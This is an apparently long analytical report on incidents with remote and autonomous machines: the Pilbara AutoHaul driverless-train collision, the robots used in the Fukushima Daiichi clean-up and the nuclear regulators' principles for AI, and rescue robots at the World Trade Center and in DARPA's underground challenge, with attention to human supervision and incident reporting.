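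A collision between two crewed trains in Queensland shows why a person in the cab matters to this kind of procedure. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB), the national accident investigator, found in its June 2026 *Ore train collision near Cloncurry final report* that the controller had few ways to check that a section of track was clear before letting a second train into it. The arrangement relied on the second train's crew to spot the obstruction in time. They might not manage this, especially with a heavy train at night, but an AutoHaul train lacks even this safeguard because it has no crew.

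### Who was in the vicinity

MQ World quoted Rio Tinto's spokesperson as saying, "There were no people within the vicinity of the incident and no injuries". The union says six workers were nearby, but press reports that relied on the union, including QMEB's *Rescuers narrowly escaped autonomous accident says industry* and OHS Career's *Rio reviewing driverless derailment*, say five. Nobody has publicly explained the difference.

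Ore wagons in the Pilbara are about ten metres long, so the crew were probably a little over two kilometres from the impact. Perhaps the company meant only the point of impact, but anyone reading its statement would have pictured an empty stretch of desert, when people were working on the train that was hit.

Two kilometres was not necessarily a safe distance. The ATSB's *Low-speed collision between trains M05519A and M05519B* (2024) describes how a BHP train moving at 12 kilometres an hour hit a stationary ore train at Port Hedland in March 2024 and pushed the whole train, about 1.4 kilometres long, forward by about 40 metres. A much smaller movement could crush someone standing between a wagon and a locomotive. The union also points out that a train can come apart anywhere along its length. Had the May train parted nearer the back, the crew could have been among the wagons that derailed.

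Each side has an interest in its version. Rio Tinto depends on the railway and was under investigation, and the union says AutoHaul's technology is being licensed to other operators. The union represents drivers, and evidence that driverless trains need more human supervision strengthens its case for keeping drivers, though it says its members have "embraced automation". The union's account of where the crew were standing deserves more weight because it comes from the crew, but its account of what went wrong in the control room is an informed guess. Rio Tinto rejected the union's claims, according to Mining Monthly, and said it was confident that AutoHaul, its signalling and its operating procedures were safe.

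At first, it was unclear which train had been moving. According to Mining Magazine's *Autonomous train derailment under investigation* (2024), the Office of the National Rail Safety Regulator (ONRSR), which enforces rail safety law, first described a recovery train hitting the ore train it had been sent to collect. ONRSR's annual report for 2023–24 instead describes a collision between an autonomous train and a "loaded standing rake" (a set of coupled wagons). The company's and the union's accounts both agree with the annual report, so the first version was probably a misunderstanding. The difference matters because readers of the first version might have blamed a recovery driver who was nowhere near the impact.

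The union also complains that, in the days after the collision, nobody asked any of the six workers to give Rio Tinto a witness statement. It says the company regularly makes workers stay late to write statements about small cuts and strained joints. Rio Tinto or ONRSR may have interviewed them later. But memories fade quickly, and a few days is a long time to wait before asking about details such as exactly when the mayday call came.

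The union says the locomotives spilled thousands of litres of diesel into a river catchment that supplies drinking water to Karratha and two other towns. But OHS Career reports that the state's water utility saw no immediate threat to the reservoir, because the weather was dry and the spill was some distance away.

### What the public would have known without the crew

The collision itself would have been hard to hide because it blocked a busy railway. Trains reports that the first of the two tracks reopened on Friday 17 May and the second a day later. Operators must also report the most serious incidents to ONRSR immediately. So the public would still have learned that a driverless train had hit some wagons, damaging three locomotives and 22 wagons, and that nobody was injured.

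Outsiders would have learned little else from the company's statement alone. Without the workers, they would probably not have known about the excessive power that reportedly broke the first train, the mayday call or the 13 minutes that followed it. They might not have heard of the override either, although a controller could have disclosed it. The photograph of the wrecked locomotives that Trains published also came from a union group, the Western Mine Workers Alliance.

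The collision could plausibly have happened with nobody there. The crew were present only because the first train had broken down more than four hours earlier. If the second train had arrived before they did, Rio Tinto's statement would have been accurate, and the same failure would have looked like an expensive accident on an empty line.

The workers could still give only a limited account. They had misunderstood the mayday call and could not see the second train coming from their end of the wagons. They could say where people were standing and what was said over the radio, but only the recorded data could show which train received the override.

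### Why the Bureau investigated one collision and not the other

The Office of the National Rail Safety Regulator (ONRSR) and the Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB) could both have investigated the collision. ONRSR explains that its investigations establish whether anyone broke rail safety law, and can lead to improvement notices, prosecution or the suspension of an operator's accreditation. ATSB looks for safety lessons rather than assigning blame, and publishes its reports. The law restricts the use of its evidence in court, which should make witnesses more willing to talk.

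ONRSR can also order an operator to investigate itself and hand over the report. It generally can't use that report as evidence against the operator. Whether it gave Rio Tinto such an order is not public.

ONRSR investigated the May collision but, according to Mining Monthly's July 2024 article *Rio Tinto in the clear with ATSB but ONRSR still on case*, ATSB did not. The headline overstates ATSB's decision, since choosing not to investigate a company doesn't clear it.

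The ATSB doesn't appear to have published a reason for this decision, but it does publish its criteria. According to its *Rail safety investigation in Australia*, the ATSB receives about 160 notifications a year that it could investigate, but can start only a limited number of investigations. It considers whether it has staff available, whether the track is part of the interstate network and, if not, whether the state provides funding. It gives passenger lines priority over freight, and also weighs the severity of the accident and the likely safety benefit of investigating.

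Several of these criteria count against investigating the Pilbara collision. The line carries ore, not passengers, and isn't part of the interstate network. Only Queensland, New South Wales and Victoria have arrangements to support the ATSB's rail work, and the Pilbara is in Western Australia. The ATSB's *Investigation prioritisation* also lists whether somebody else is likely to carry out a credible investigation. ONRSR had already started an investigation. Any of these could explain the decision, but the dated version of the rail criteria (ATSB, 2025) appeared more than a year later, so the criteria may have been different at the time.

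The lack of injuries may not be why ATSB did not investigate the May collision. Under its rail criteria, deaths, injuries and damage don't necessarily indicate how much there is to learn, and near misses deserve consideration. ATSB did investigate the Port Hedland collision, which happened two months before the one in May and caused no injuries or damage. That collision was also on a mining company's railway in Western Australia, so a lack of state funding doesn't automatically rule out an investigation. ATSB chose a limited investigation with a short report, which it said would allow "greater industry awareness" of the findings.

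That short report gives a detailed account of the BHP driver, who had set the train moving and then acknowledged four audible alerts designed to check that a driver is awake. The driver remembered none of the alerts and woke when the trains collided. In the months before, the driver had needed surgery for two suspected spider bites, the first in the company's accommodation, and had begun sleeping with the lights on and waking to spray insecticide. The ATSB concluded that poor sleep had left the driver less alert. BHP added fatigue checks and proposed changes to the alert system, including random intervals between alerts so that drivers can't respond out of habit.

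The locomotive's data showed that somebody pressed the button each time, which on its own would suggest an attentive driver. Only the driver could tell investigators about the spiders. A driverless train can't have this problem, but its controllers and supervisors can be tired or confused, and a log of their commands would be just as misleading about their state of mind.

The ATSB had also examined an accident that looks more like the one in May, a 2019 collision in which a crewed ore train ran into stationary wagons near Weipa in Queensland, a state that does fund the ATSB's work. The investigation produced ten findings, according to the ATSB's *Multiple safety actions taken in response to Weipa train collision* (2023). The May collision in the Pilbara destroyed or badly damaged far more than the one at Port Hedland did, yet no comparable public report on it exists.

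### What the regulator has published since

The most informative official statement is one paragraph in the 2023–24 annual report. ONRSR had reviewed Rio Tinto's immediate response and carried out follow-up inspections. It was investigating whether "project change management practices", meaning how the company introduced changes to its railway, had affected the safety of the autonomous system. That line of investigation would make sense if a recently introduced override had gone to the wrong train, but it would also cover many other changes.

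ONRSR reported that 33 investigations were still under way in June 2025 and described several others, but its account of that year's investigations didn't mention the Pilbara. The list of prosecutions on its website in July 2026 also included no case about the collision.

The regulator may still have found something wrong, because prosecutions can take years. In 2024–25, it brought charges over three incidents from between July 2022 and January 2023. In April 2024, two rail organisations were fined for a fatal derailment at Wallan, in Victoria, that had happened more than four years earlier. A case against Rio Tinto could still follow, but for now there is no published finding about the cause and no known penalty.

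Human witnesses can obstruct an investigation too. After a serious train collision in Queensland in August 2022, a driver was fined $5,000 for failing to appear before ONRSR's investigators. With a driverless train, the operator could cause a similar problem by withholding its logs, but ONRSR can demand documents.

### Other derailments

AutoHaul trains had derailed before the collision. Mining Monthly reported that 20 wagons at the rear of one train derailed in September 2022 on the line to the Gudai-Darri mine. Up to 30 wagons of another train derailed near the port of Dampier in June 2023, and about 38 wagons of an empty train derailed in February 2024.

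After the February derailment, Richard Cohen, the Rio Tinto executive in charge of its railway, said that AutoHaul had "worked as required", according to QMEB. This may well be true, since a broken rail or a faulty wheel can derail a train with or without a driver. But, as with the haul trucks, there is nobody in the cab to feel a rough patch and report it.

Trains with drivers also have serious accidents. In 2018, BHP had to derail a 268-wagon ore train that ran away after its driver got out to inspect it. ONRSR's *Rail Safety Report 2023–2024* counts five collisions on Australian running lines that year, with no deaths or serious injuries. It separates them by whether a passenger train was involved, not by whether the trains had drivers, so these national figures can't be used to compare driverless trains with others.

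The following year's annual report mentions no new AutoHaul accident, although it describes only a few of the regulator's 346 enquiries. One of those concerned a driverless Sydney metro train that left a station with a door open in April 2025 and reached 99 kilometres an hour before stopping in a tunnel.

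## Robots in the damaged reactors at Fukushima Daiichi

An earthquake and tsunami wrecked the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear power plant in north-eastern Japan in March 2011. The fuel in three of its reactors melted, mixed with the structures around it and hardened. An estimated 880 tonnes of this debris is still there, and the plant's owner, Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), has to remove it with machines, without anyone going near it. Workers still have to carry, assemble and push the machines, and a mistake they made stopped the first attempt to take a sample of the debris, in August 2024.

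### Why people can stay only minutes

Japanese law allows a nuclear worker a radiation dose of up to 50 millisieverts in a year and 100 over five years, according to the Japan Atomic Energy Agency's *Controlling worker exposure inside the building*. After years of clean-up, the dose rate around the opening into the Unit 2 reactor averages 2 to 3 millisieverts an hour. At the higher rate, someone working there for 30 minutes would receive 1.5 millisieverts, so they could do this only about 13 times a year without eventually exceeding the five-year limit. The clean-up will take decades, so managers plan a dose for each day's work, and the crew leaves when its exposure approaches that dose.

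Radiation levels inside are far higher. TEPCO's *Results of RPV internal investigation using the existing reactor water level instrument* (2026) gives maximum dose rates of 15 to 70 gray an hour in and around the Unit 2 reactor vessel. For gamma rays, a gray is roughly 1,000 millisieverts, so a person there would exceed the five-year limit in 5 to 25 seconds.

In August 2024, small groups took turns beside the robot in shifts of 15 to 30 minutes. Yasunobu Yokokawa, a team leader, said in Associated Press' *'Nervous and rushed'* (2025) that the time limit had made the workers feel nervous and rushed. Full-face masks made it hard to see and breathe, and three layers of gloves made the workers' fingers clumsy.

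### How the device was meant to work

The telescopic device looks like a fishing rod with a gripper on the end and can extend up to 22 metres, according to World Nuclear News' *Fuel debris removal attempt halted at Fukushima Daiichi*. It enters through an existing opening in the containment vessel, the sealed structure around the reactor. An isolation valve keeps the opening shut when nothing is passing through. Workers push in a guide pipe, then attach five 1.5-metre push pipes, one behind another, and use them to push the device in and later pull it out. Once the device is inside, operators in a remote control room extend the arm and lower the gripper, watching through four cameras. TEPCO hoped to bring back up to 3 grams of fuel debris.

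The operation used no AI and was only partly remote, because workers had to push the device in by hand and adjust its position on site. The Japan Atomic Energy Agency advises planners to count the radiation dose that people receive while installing, maintaining and repairing remote machines, because using a robot does not remove that work.

### Five pipes in the wrong order

The fullest account of what went wrong is TEPCO's *Causes and Countermeasures for Suspension of Unit 2 PCV Fuel Debris Trial* (2024). On 27 July, a contractor's workers brought the five push pipes into the reactor building and began moving them to a passage near the device. They had moved pipes 2 to 5 when their doses approached the day's planned limit, so they left pipe 1 behind. Anxious to get out, they didn't do a final check, and they told the main contractor's work manager that they had moved all five. The manager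 didn't go in to look because of the radiation.

The next day, the manager told the workers to start threading a cable through the pipes. The workers could see only four, assumed that pipe 1 was already attached to the device, and threaded the cable through pipes 2, 3, 4 and 5. The manager then went in, noticed that a pipe was missing, and found it where the workers had left it.

At this point the manager could have discovered the mistake by reading the number on the pipe, but assumed it was pipe 2. Pipes 2, 3 and 4 have the same design, so putting it just before pipe 5 seemed harmless, and would expose the workers to less radiation than starting again. The pipe was actually pipe 1, so the order was now 2, 3, 4, 1, 5. TEPCO confirmed that the cable was in but didn't check the order of the pipes, because it assumed that the workers had laid them out as they had in training.

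The pipes stayed in the wrong order for more than three weeks. On the morning of 22 August, workers pushed the guide pipe up to the isolation valve and prepared to attach the first push pipe. A final check at the site showed that it was the wrong pipe, and work stopped about an hour after it had begun. Pipe 1 lacks some of the screw holes that the others have, so the pipes would not have connected properly. The workers couldn't correct the order within their time limit, according to the Times Colonist's *A robot resumes mission to retrieve a piece of melted fuel*.

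Asia Business Daily's *Japanese Media Criticizes Tokyo Electric Power's Nuclear Plant Management Failure* reports that Japan's public broadcaster, NHK, found that neither TEPCO nor the main contractor had checked the order of the pipes on site in nearly a month. It also quotes a broader version of the finding, that neither company had checked the site even once. This version is overstated if TEPCO's account is right, because the main contractor's manager was there on 28 July and handled the pipe that was out of place. The manager's presence did not help, because the manager was trying to save time and thought the question was already settled.

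### How radiation weakened the checks

Radiation interfered with the checks at almost every step. It cut short the work of carrying the pipes, and it gave the workers a reason to hurry their report and the manager a reason to accept it. The workers' protective gear made the numbers on the pipes hard to read. Operators in the control room couldn't see the numbers at all, so watching remotely would not have caught the mistake.

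Training hadn't covered this part of the job either. The main contractor had rehearsed the cable work in a mock-up, but with the pipes already in the right order, so nobody practised reading the numbers. It hadn't rehearsed carrying the pipes because it regarded this as ordinary preparation. TEPCO had left such preparation off its list of tasks to check because it was concentrating on steps that could endanger workers or release radiation.

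That was a sensible use of the few minutes available, but it meant that nobody closely checked the most routine part of the operation. TEPCO said the mistake had created no safety problem. In response, it added clearer markings to the pipes and promised to check work in high-dose areas directly. Its president, Tomoaki Kobayakawa, checked the order of the pipes in person the day before work resumed, according to Arab News' *TEPCO resumes nuclear debris removal work* (2024).

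TEPCO is reporting on itself, so its account deserves some caution, but the account includes embarrassing details about the company's own checks and came out two weeks after the failure. Public attention probably explains much of this openness. Reporters were following the Fukushima work closely, and the Japanese government's chief spokesman commented when the work resumed.

### Two screens with no picture

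The device passed through the isolation valve on 10 September. A week later, while operators were checking conditions inside the vessel, the pictures from two of the four cameras disappeared and the monitors showed only a colour test pattern. Both cameras were at the tip, where the operators most needed to see.

TEPCO's *The status of Unit 2 fuel debris trial retrieval* (2024) describes how staff narrowed down the fault. The pictures went from the cameras to converters in the reactor building, then along a fibre-optic line to the control room. Staff swapped the cables so that each camera fed a different converter. The test pattern moved to the monitors now connected to the two suspect cameras, which showed that the line to the control room was working and the fault was closer to the cameras. Two days after the failure, TEPCO still didn't know the cause. Associated Press later reported that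 high radioactivity had made a camera fail.

A missing picture is an obvious failure, so the operators stopped, and TEPCO didn't resume until 28 October. If the image had frozen instead, they might have kept steering by an outdated view. A photograph in TEPCO's *Recommencement of the Unit 2 fuel debris trial retrieval* (2024) shows its staff "witnessing the work in the remote operations room". The staff could watch the operators there, but depended on the same cameras to see the retrieval.

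The device brought out its first sample on 7 November 2024 and a second on 22 April 2025, according to *Decommissioning of Fukushima Daiichi NPS* (2025), by Japan's economy ministry, METI. The Independent reported that before the second attempt, workers trained intensively on the order of the pipes and on camera problems, and TEPCO fitted a new camera and made the tip steadier. The two samples together weigh about 0.9 grams, roughly a billionth of the estimated total, but analysts learned that the first was full of small voids and likely to crumble, which is useful for designing a tool to cut or grip more of the material.

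### Robots that never came back

TEPCO could replace the cameras because the device came out again, but several earlier robots did not. In October 2011, a tracked robot called Quince was on an upper floor of the Unit 2 building when a communication cable broke, and its operators could no longer control it. In April 2015, a snake-like robot got stuck in the Unit 1 containment vessel. In February 2017, TEPCO sent a "scorpion-shaped" robot into Unit 2, but it stalled before it reached the area under the reactor, and TEPCO cut its cable and left it there.

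These robots sent pictures and measurements through their cables, so everything they had already sent was safe. World Nuclear News reports that TEPCO expected the scorpion robot's information to help it plan the clean-up, even though the robot had missed its target. If the robots had stored their data on board, as a machine without a cable might have to, nearly all of it would have been lost with them.

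TEPCO couldn't take the robots apart to find out why they had failed. Engineers who can inspect a stalled robot can see whether dirt jammed its tracks or radiation ruined a motor, but with only the last few minutes of video and telemetry, they often have to guess. Rescue teams have the same problem when they abandon robots in collapsed buildings and mines. As a result, the next robot may be protected against the wrong problem. In 2018, TEPCO used a simpler device, a camera hanging from a telescopic pole, which reached the area under the reactor and found part of a fuel assembly on the floor.

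### What TEPCO found in the footage afterwards

In March 2026, TEPCO flew tiny drones inside the Unit 3 containment vessel, which they could enter only through a pipe about 14 centimetres wide. Each drone weighed 95 grams and could fly for about 13 minutes. TEPCO's *Unit 3 PCV Internal Investigation (non-submerged area) using Micro-drones* (2026) reports 21 flights over 11 days without a crash. Fog limited the view to about three metres. The radio signal was too weak on the south-east side, so nobody knows what that side looks like.

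TEPCO also used camera footage to estimate dose rates. Radiation hitting a camera's sensor leaves white specks in the picture, and their number rises in proportion to the dose rate. The dose rate measured near the entrance was 0.6 gray an hour, so footage from elsewhere with five times as many specks would give an estimate of about 3 gray an hour. The estimates ranged from 0.5 to 6 gray an hour outside the pedestal, the concrete structure that supports the reactor vessel, and from 1.5 to 7.5 inside it.

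In laboratory tests with two common radioactive elements, the method was accurate to within about 20% at dose rates below 10 gray an hour. But other substances in the reactor may leave a different number of specks, and glare can make the count inaccurate. The estimates are probably good enough to show which areas have the highest dose rates, and TEPCO obtained them without fitting another instrument to a very small drone.

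When staff first reviewed the drone footage, they saw no notable damage to the pedestal wall. Months after the flights, having combined the images into a three-dimensional model, they noticed that a piece of the wall about 10 centimetres by 5 was missing. They reviewed the footage again, found no other gaps in the parts that the drones had filmed, and concluded that the missing piece hardly affects the wall's strength. Judging by the model, one drone also seems to have flown about 40 centimetres above the bottom of the reactor vessel, so it was probably inside the vessel for a moment.

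A person standing by the wall might also have missed the gap, and couldn't have gone back to look. The drones' recordings let TEPCO look again, but only because someone spent months studying flights that had apparently gone perfectly, which few companies would do for a routine job.

### The new arm

TEPCO's next machine for Unit 2 is a 4.6-tonne robotic arm about 22 metres long. It still relies on conventional automation. Operators start each movement program, which they have tested on a full-size mock-up, and watch the arm on camera and in a virtual model of its surroundings. In places, the gap around the arm is only 10 to 20 millimetres.

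The 2024 camera failure led TEPCO to test the arm's cameras under radiation. According to TEPCO's *Unit 2 PCV Internal Investigation/Status of Fuel Debris Trial Retrieval* (2026), the tests did not confirm the manufacturer's specified radiation resistance, and TEPCO couldn't get spares. It switched the most exposed cameras to a model from its earlier work. That model performed as specified, but its limit was lower than the dose TEPCO expected on the job. TEPCO therefore assumes these cameras will fail and plans to have a second, two-armed robot replace them as they wear out, which seems wiser than trusting the specification.

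TEPCO also practised withdrawing the arm without any working cameras, using only the control program and the virtual model. This rehearsal is valuable, but the model shows only what was there at the last measurement. A cable that had fallen across the arm's path since then would be missing from the model, much like the unsurveyed earth banks that driverless trucks reversed over in Western Australia.

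Operators also monitor the electric current in each joint's motor, since an unusual current can be an early sign of trouble. They plan to withdraw the arm before it fails completely. If the tip breaks, they will cut it off and recover the rest. If the whole arm gets stuck, they may have to cut through it, which TEPCO says would take a long time.

Tests outside the reactor caught several faults. TEPCO (2026) explained in April that water had seeped into a connector and caused a communications error. Staff sealed the connector. In July, after the arm had arrived at Unit 2, the brake on one joint wouldn't release. TEPCO had replaced that joint's motor during maintenance, and it had passed its tests. The isolation valve was still shut when the fault appeared, so staff could still reach the arm to repair it. If the fault had appeared a few weeks later, the arm might have become stuck inside.

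The arm finally went in on 2 October 2026, according to Jiji Press's *TEPCO Begins Probe inside Meltdown-Hit Fukushima Reactor* (2026). It will spend about half a year cutting away rails and cables with water jets and collecting images and measurements. TEPCO expects to take several more grams of debris in 2027.

Another remote job at Unit 2 is going better. In June 2026, TEPCO began lifting spent fuel out of the reactor's storage pool with remote-controlled cranes. A worker quoted in *Fuel Removal at Fukushima Reactor Going Smoothly* (2026) credited repeated practice with dummy fuel of almost the same shape and weight. The job is also easier because the fuel is intact and the building never exploded.

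### How nuclear regulators approach AI

None of these machines used AI to decide where to move, but nuclear regulators are already considering what they would want to know about one that did. The main joint statement is *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (2024), by the Canadian, British and US regulators (CNSC, ONR and US NRC). In *New paper's international considerations for AI in the nuclear sector* (2024), ONR describes it as the first set of AI principles produced jointly by nuclear regulators from different countries. The joint paper is neither a requirement nor official guidance.

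The regulators sort AI systems by how much they do without a person and how serious a failure would be. They worry most when both are high, because a person may not have time to check an output before the machine acts on it. A system that only gives advice leaves more time to check, but an unnoticed error, such as one in the design of safety equipment, could still be very dangerous.

One of the regulators' examples closely resembles decommissioning work. Workers often handle radioactive material in a glove box, a sealed cabinet with gloves built into its wall. The regulators suggest that if an AI-controlled robot did this instead, the risk of it damaging the cabinet might be negligible compared with the radiation the workers would avoid. They also advise designers to plan how to recover from a failure.

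The regulators suggest limiting what an AI system can do by surrounding it with simpler technology. If a conventional controller blocks every command outside a safe range, engineers don't need to predict every mistake the AI might make. This would work well for a robot arm that could do harm by moving too far or pushing too hard. It is harder to define a safe range for a system that identifies debris in a photograph, because a wrong answer looks as acceptable as a right one.

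The regulators call for continuous monitoring of the AI system and its physical surroundings. They suggest tracking the system's accuracy and error rates, and adding alarms for doubtful results. They also warn that people who supervise a reliable machine tend to stop checking it, and are then no longer an effective backup. TEPCO and its contractor made a similar mistake with the pipes, though they were relying on what other people had told them rather than on a machine.

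An AI model's accuracy is hard to measure inside a wrecked reactor, however, because checking it requires knowing the right answers. A model might label thousands of objects in drone footage as melted fuel, but TEPCO has less than a gram of the real material to compare them with. Good results from a mock-up would help only if the mock-up looked like the reactor. The regulators make a related point about a fire detector, which may perform differently in a building other than the one it was trained in.

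They write that no method exists to calculate how likely an AI component is to fail, and that most AI systems are too complex for testing alone to provide significant assurance. If a system keeps learning, its earlier test results may also no longer apply. The safety argument therefore has to rest largely on the equipment around the AI. Engineers usually set out such an argument in an assurance case, which *Autonomy and Safety Assurance in the Early Development of Robotics and Autonomous Systems* (2025) defines as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system has some key property such as safety.

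Regulators have begun to practise on invented cases. Nuclear News' *OECD NEA project gets ahead of AI use in nuclear industry* (2026) describes an exercise by the nuclear agency of the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries, in which participants developed a mock case for AI that monitors a power plant in real time. Before a company spends money on a real system, such exercises can reveal disagreements about what would count as enough evidence, but they can't supply operating experience.

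AI-controlled robots at Fukushima are still only a plan. The Japanese government and TEPCO intend to form a consortium by the end of 2026 to discuss using them, according to Kim (2026) in the Korean news site iNews24. The candidates include drones that inspect buildings, robots that collect data, and arms that cut up and remove pipes. TEPCO hopes to start removing debris from Unit 3 on a large scale in fiscal 2037, and these machines would first survey the area and clear a way in. Under the three regulators' scheme, a drone that only takes pictures would probably need much less evidence than an arm that cuts pipes beside melted fuel, although Japan's regulator did not sign the paper.

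## Robots at disaster sites

Rescue teams often send robots into places nobody has mapped, and may have only minutes to prepare, whereas TEPCO could rehearse for months before each trip into a reactor. Rescue robots look for survivors in collapsed buildings, mines and tunnels, check whether a structure is about to fall, and measure gas and heat before people go in. Operators steer many of them remotely, while some newer ones explore by themselves and use AI models to recognise objects in their camera images.

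Communicating with robots at disaster sites is difficult because rock, concrete and steel weaken or block radio signals. A cable can carry power and pictures, but it catches on debris. Teams can also drop small radio relays behind a robot, or let it travel out of range and return with its data. If it doesn't return, nobody learns what it found while out of contact.

### The World Trade Center

The first known use of robots in urban search and rescue followed the attack on the World Trade Center in September 2001. In *Trial by Fire* (2004), Robin Murphy, a roboticist who led one of the four robot teams there, reports that the robots had no AI and that people steered all of them remotely. The models used most were the size of a shoebox and trailed a cable. They could go 5 to 20 metres into the rubble, while a camera on a pole reached about 2 metres.

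Between 11 and 21 September, rescuers called the robots out eight times but used them only four times, to inspect eight gaps in the rubble. A robot spent an average of 6 minutes and 44 seconds inside. On one 12-hour shift, the team searched for 13 minutes and spent most of the rest waiting.

One picture from a robot's camera shows the remains of three victims. Many rescue workers watched the video at the site, some repeatedly, but they identified only one of the three. Firefighters in Florida noticed the other two when they reviewed the tapes later. Murphy concludes that unaided human eyesight may not be good enough for this work, especially when people are exhausted. The number of other remains the searchers missed is unknown, because nobody knows how many were there.

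The firefighters had tapes to review because Murphy's university team had recorded the view from each robot and kept field notes, but somebody recorded over the tapes of two runs on 12 September. The police didn't allow filming of the surroundings, so there is usually no outside footage of where a robot went in.

The tapes also showed problems that nobody would have reported as incidents. Something blocked the camera for an average of 18% of each run. Operators of the small robots spent about a tenth of their time adjusting the headlights, although the camera automatically cancelled out nearly any change they made. They told the researchers they were trying anything to get a better view.

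The team used a wireless robot only once, and lost it. Its signal cut in and out for 1 minute and 40 seconds, then disappeared seven minutes into the run, when the robot was on its way back and about ten metres from the entrance. The team pulled on its safety rope, but the rope broke.

### How often the robots failed

The best-known reliability figures for such machines are also old. They come from *How UGVs physically fail in the field* (Carlson and Murphy, 2005), which combined ten studies of 15 models of unmanned ground vehicle. One study covered the World Trade Center, another followed 13 robots in regular use for two years, and the other eight were field tests at a US Army base. On average, the robots ran for 6 to 20 hours before something failed. In one test, there were 35 failures in 32 days.

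The main cause of failure differed between studies. In one, half the failures came from effectors, the parts that move the robot or act on its surroundings, and in another, 54% came from the control system. Designers had also built many of the robots for a narrow range of conditions. These machines are more than twenty years old, so their failure rates are a poor guide to how often current robots break down.

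Operators also caused failures. *Analysis of How Mobile Robots Fail in the Field* (Carlson, 2004) classified 44 examples from 13 studies as either mistakes, where the operator chose the wrong action, or slips, where the operator chose the right action but carried it out badly. Slips were more common. *Human-Robot Team Performance Compared to Full Robot Autonomy* (Robinson, Williams and colleagues, 2022) cites earlier research in which operators contributed to more than half of robot failures. Hardware could also have contributed to half or more, because a failure can have both physical and human causes.

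The range of 6 to 20 hours depends partly on what counts as a failure. At the World Trade Center, the person holding the robot's cable pulled it about eight times per run to stop it tangling, and used it another nine times to help the robot over an obstacle or deeper into the rubble. If these interventions counted as failures, the robots would have failed about every 24 seconds.

Even by a stricter definition, both robots the team used on the night of 18 September broke down within the 13 minutes of searching. A robot that fails every six hours on average has about a 4% chance of failing in that time. One night is a tiny sample, but real rubble was probably much harder on the robots than most of the tests. The count depended on having researchers there, because a rescue team that has just replaced a broken robot with a spare has more urgent work than recording why it broke.

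### One supervisor and four robots

Later robots could explore without a driver, but people still had to look at what the robots found. DARPA, the US military's research agency, tested such robots in an underground competition whose final took place in a Kentucky cavern in September 2021. The organisers hid 40 objects, including backpacks, phones and dummies representing survivors. Each team had an hour to find them, and only one person per team could supervise the robots. A team scored a point for each object it named and located to within five metres.

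*Flexible Supervised Autonomy for Exploration in Subterranean Environments* (Biggie, Rush et al., 2023) describes the team that came third, with 18 points against 23 for each of the top two. The team's two four-legged and two wheeled robots chose their own routes. They used an AI model trained on photographs to look for objects and sent reports to the supervisor, who could also watch low-resolution video when a robot was in contact.

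The team scored 11 objects that a camera could recognise. The AI model had missed five of them, but the supervisor found those five in the video, which the team hadn't originally planned to send.

But the supervisor was also overloaded, much like the controllers of driverless mine trucks. Besides launching the robots, the supervisor drove them by hand five times, for a total of 18 minutes. More than half of that time went on steering one robot through fog, which led to six more points. The supervisor also had to check 21 reports of objects seen by the cameras, ten of which were false alarms. Two of the four robots failed within 40 minutes, one from a hardware fault and the other because it slipped on a rock and fell.

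The robots came near 25 of the 40 objects, and the team reported 19 of them. The other six show that a failure to notice something can occur at three points. A sensor may not capture the event, the data may not reach a person, or the person may not recognise what the data shows.

| Unreported object | Captured by a sensor | Reached the supervisor | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vent above a corner | Yes | Yes | The supervisor never reviewed the pictures |
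| Helmet | Yes | Yes | The supervisor never reviewed the pictures |
| Vent found late in the run | Yes | Yes | The supervisor didn't notice the robot's report |
| Vent by a subway platform | Yes | No | The AI model missed it, and the video sent back didn't show it |
| Fire extinguisher | Yes, in a few frames | No | The AI model missed it, and the robot was out of contact |
| Gas source | Apparently not | No | A robot passed about a metre away without registering it |

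The first vent is the clearest example. One robot had lost track of its position and was heading home, so the supervisor turned to the other robots. The lost robot stopped for 33 seconds and sent back a series of pictures showing the vent. Then it drove on and got stuck on the corner below the vent. By the time the supervisor checked on the robot again, the pictures were in an archive, and nobody looked at them for the rest of the hour. In the last few minutes, the supervisor checked some other archived pictures and found a different helmet, which earned the team its final point.

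Biggie and colleagues summarise the last three objects in the table as being where the robots couldn't communicate. Their more detailed notes suggest that this wasn't the problem with the gas source, because the robot that passed it had nothing to send. If that is right, the results can be written as a calculation:

chance of detection = chance of capture × chance of transmission × chance of recognition

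24/25 × 22/24 × 19/22 = 19/25, or 76%

The robots captured 24 of the 25 objects, data on 22 of those reached the supervisor, and the supervisor or the AI model recognised 19. The team scored 18 because it gave the wrong location for one of the 19. The largest loss came at recognition, where a better camera or radio would not have helped. However, the numbers are small, and objects that sit still are easier to find than a brief malfunction.

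A second person looking at the pictures might have helped, but the rules didn't allow one. The help might have been limited, since many people looked at the same video at the World Trade Center and still missed two victims. One big advantage of a competition is that the organisers knew where all 40 objects were, so the team could find out afterwards exactly what it had missed.

### Sixteen search missions

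Robinson and colleagues tested how much the human operator adds. They worked with the Australian team that had tied for the top score in the same competition. They first analysed four earlier hour-long runs in caves. Operators had steered the robots by hand for less than 4% of that time, which suggested that the robots might manage without them.

The researchers then ran 12 half-hour missions, each with 16 hidden objects, on an outdoor course in Brisbane. In half the missions, an operator could direct the robots or take over the controls. In the other half, the robots explored alone and the operator only checked their reports of objects. Two highly experienced operators took turns, usually with three robots. The robots used AI models to detect objects in both conditions.

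When an operator directed the robots, they covered about 11% more ground than when they explored alone, and the teams found 90 of the 96 objects instead of 81. The 81 seems to include two objects that the operator confirmed after time had run out, because the results for the individual missions add up to 79.

Most of the difference comes from one pair of missions on the same course. The operator's team found 14 objects there, while the robots on their own found only seven because they couldn't get past a narrow gap. In the other five pairs, the operators' teams were ahead by 76 to 72, even without the two late objects. An operator therefore seems to matter much more when the robots get stuck than when they are doing well. Two safety-related events occurred with an operator in charge and three without, too few to show a difference.

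When operators were busy directing robots, they opened a report an average of 1 minute and 43 seconds after the robot detected the object, compared with 1 minute and 8 seconds when they had nothing else to do. Some delays were much longer. In the first mission, a robot detected the dummy survivor after 43 seconds, and the operator first looked at the picture more than ten minutes later. The researchers hadn't asked the operators to be quick, so a real rescue team might look sooner.

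The operators also knew little about some of the robots' problems. One said after a mission that the robots hadn't been in danger "as far as I know", which Robinson and colleagues take to mean that robots may have entered dangerous positions without the operator's knowledge. The other said the only way to find out that a motor had failed was to come back to that robot and see that it hadn't moved. These two people's remarks don't show how often operators missed such problems.

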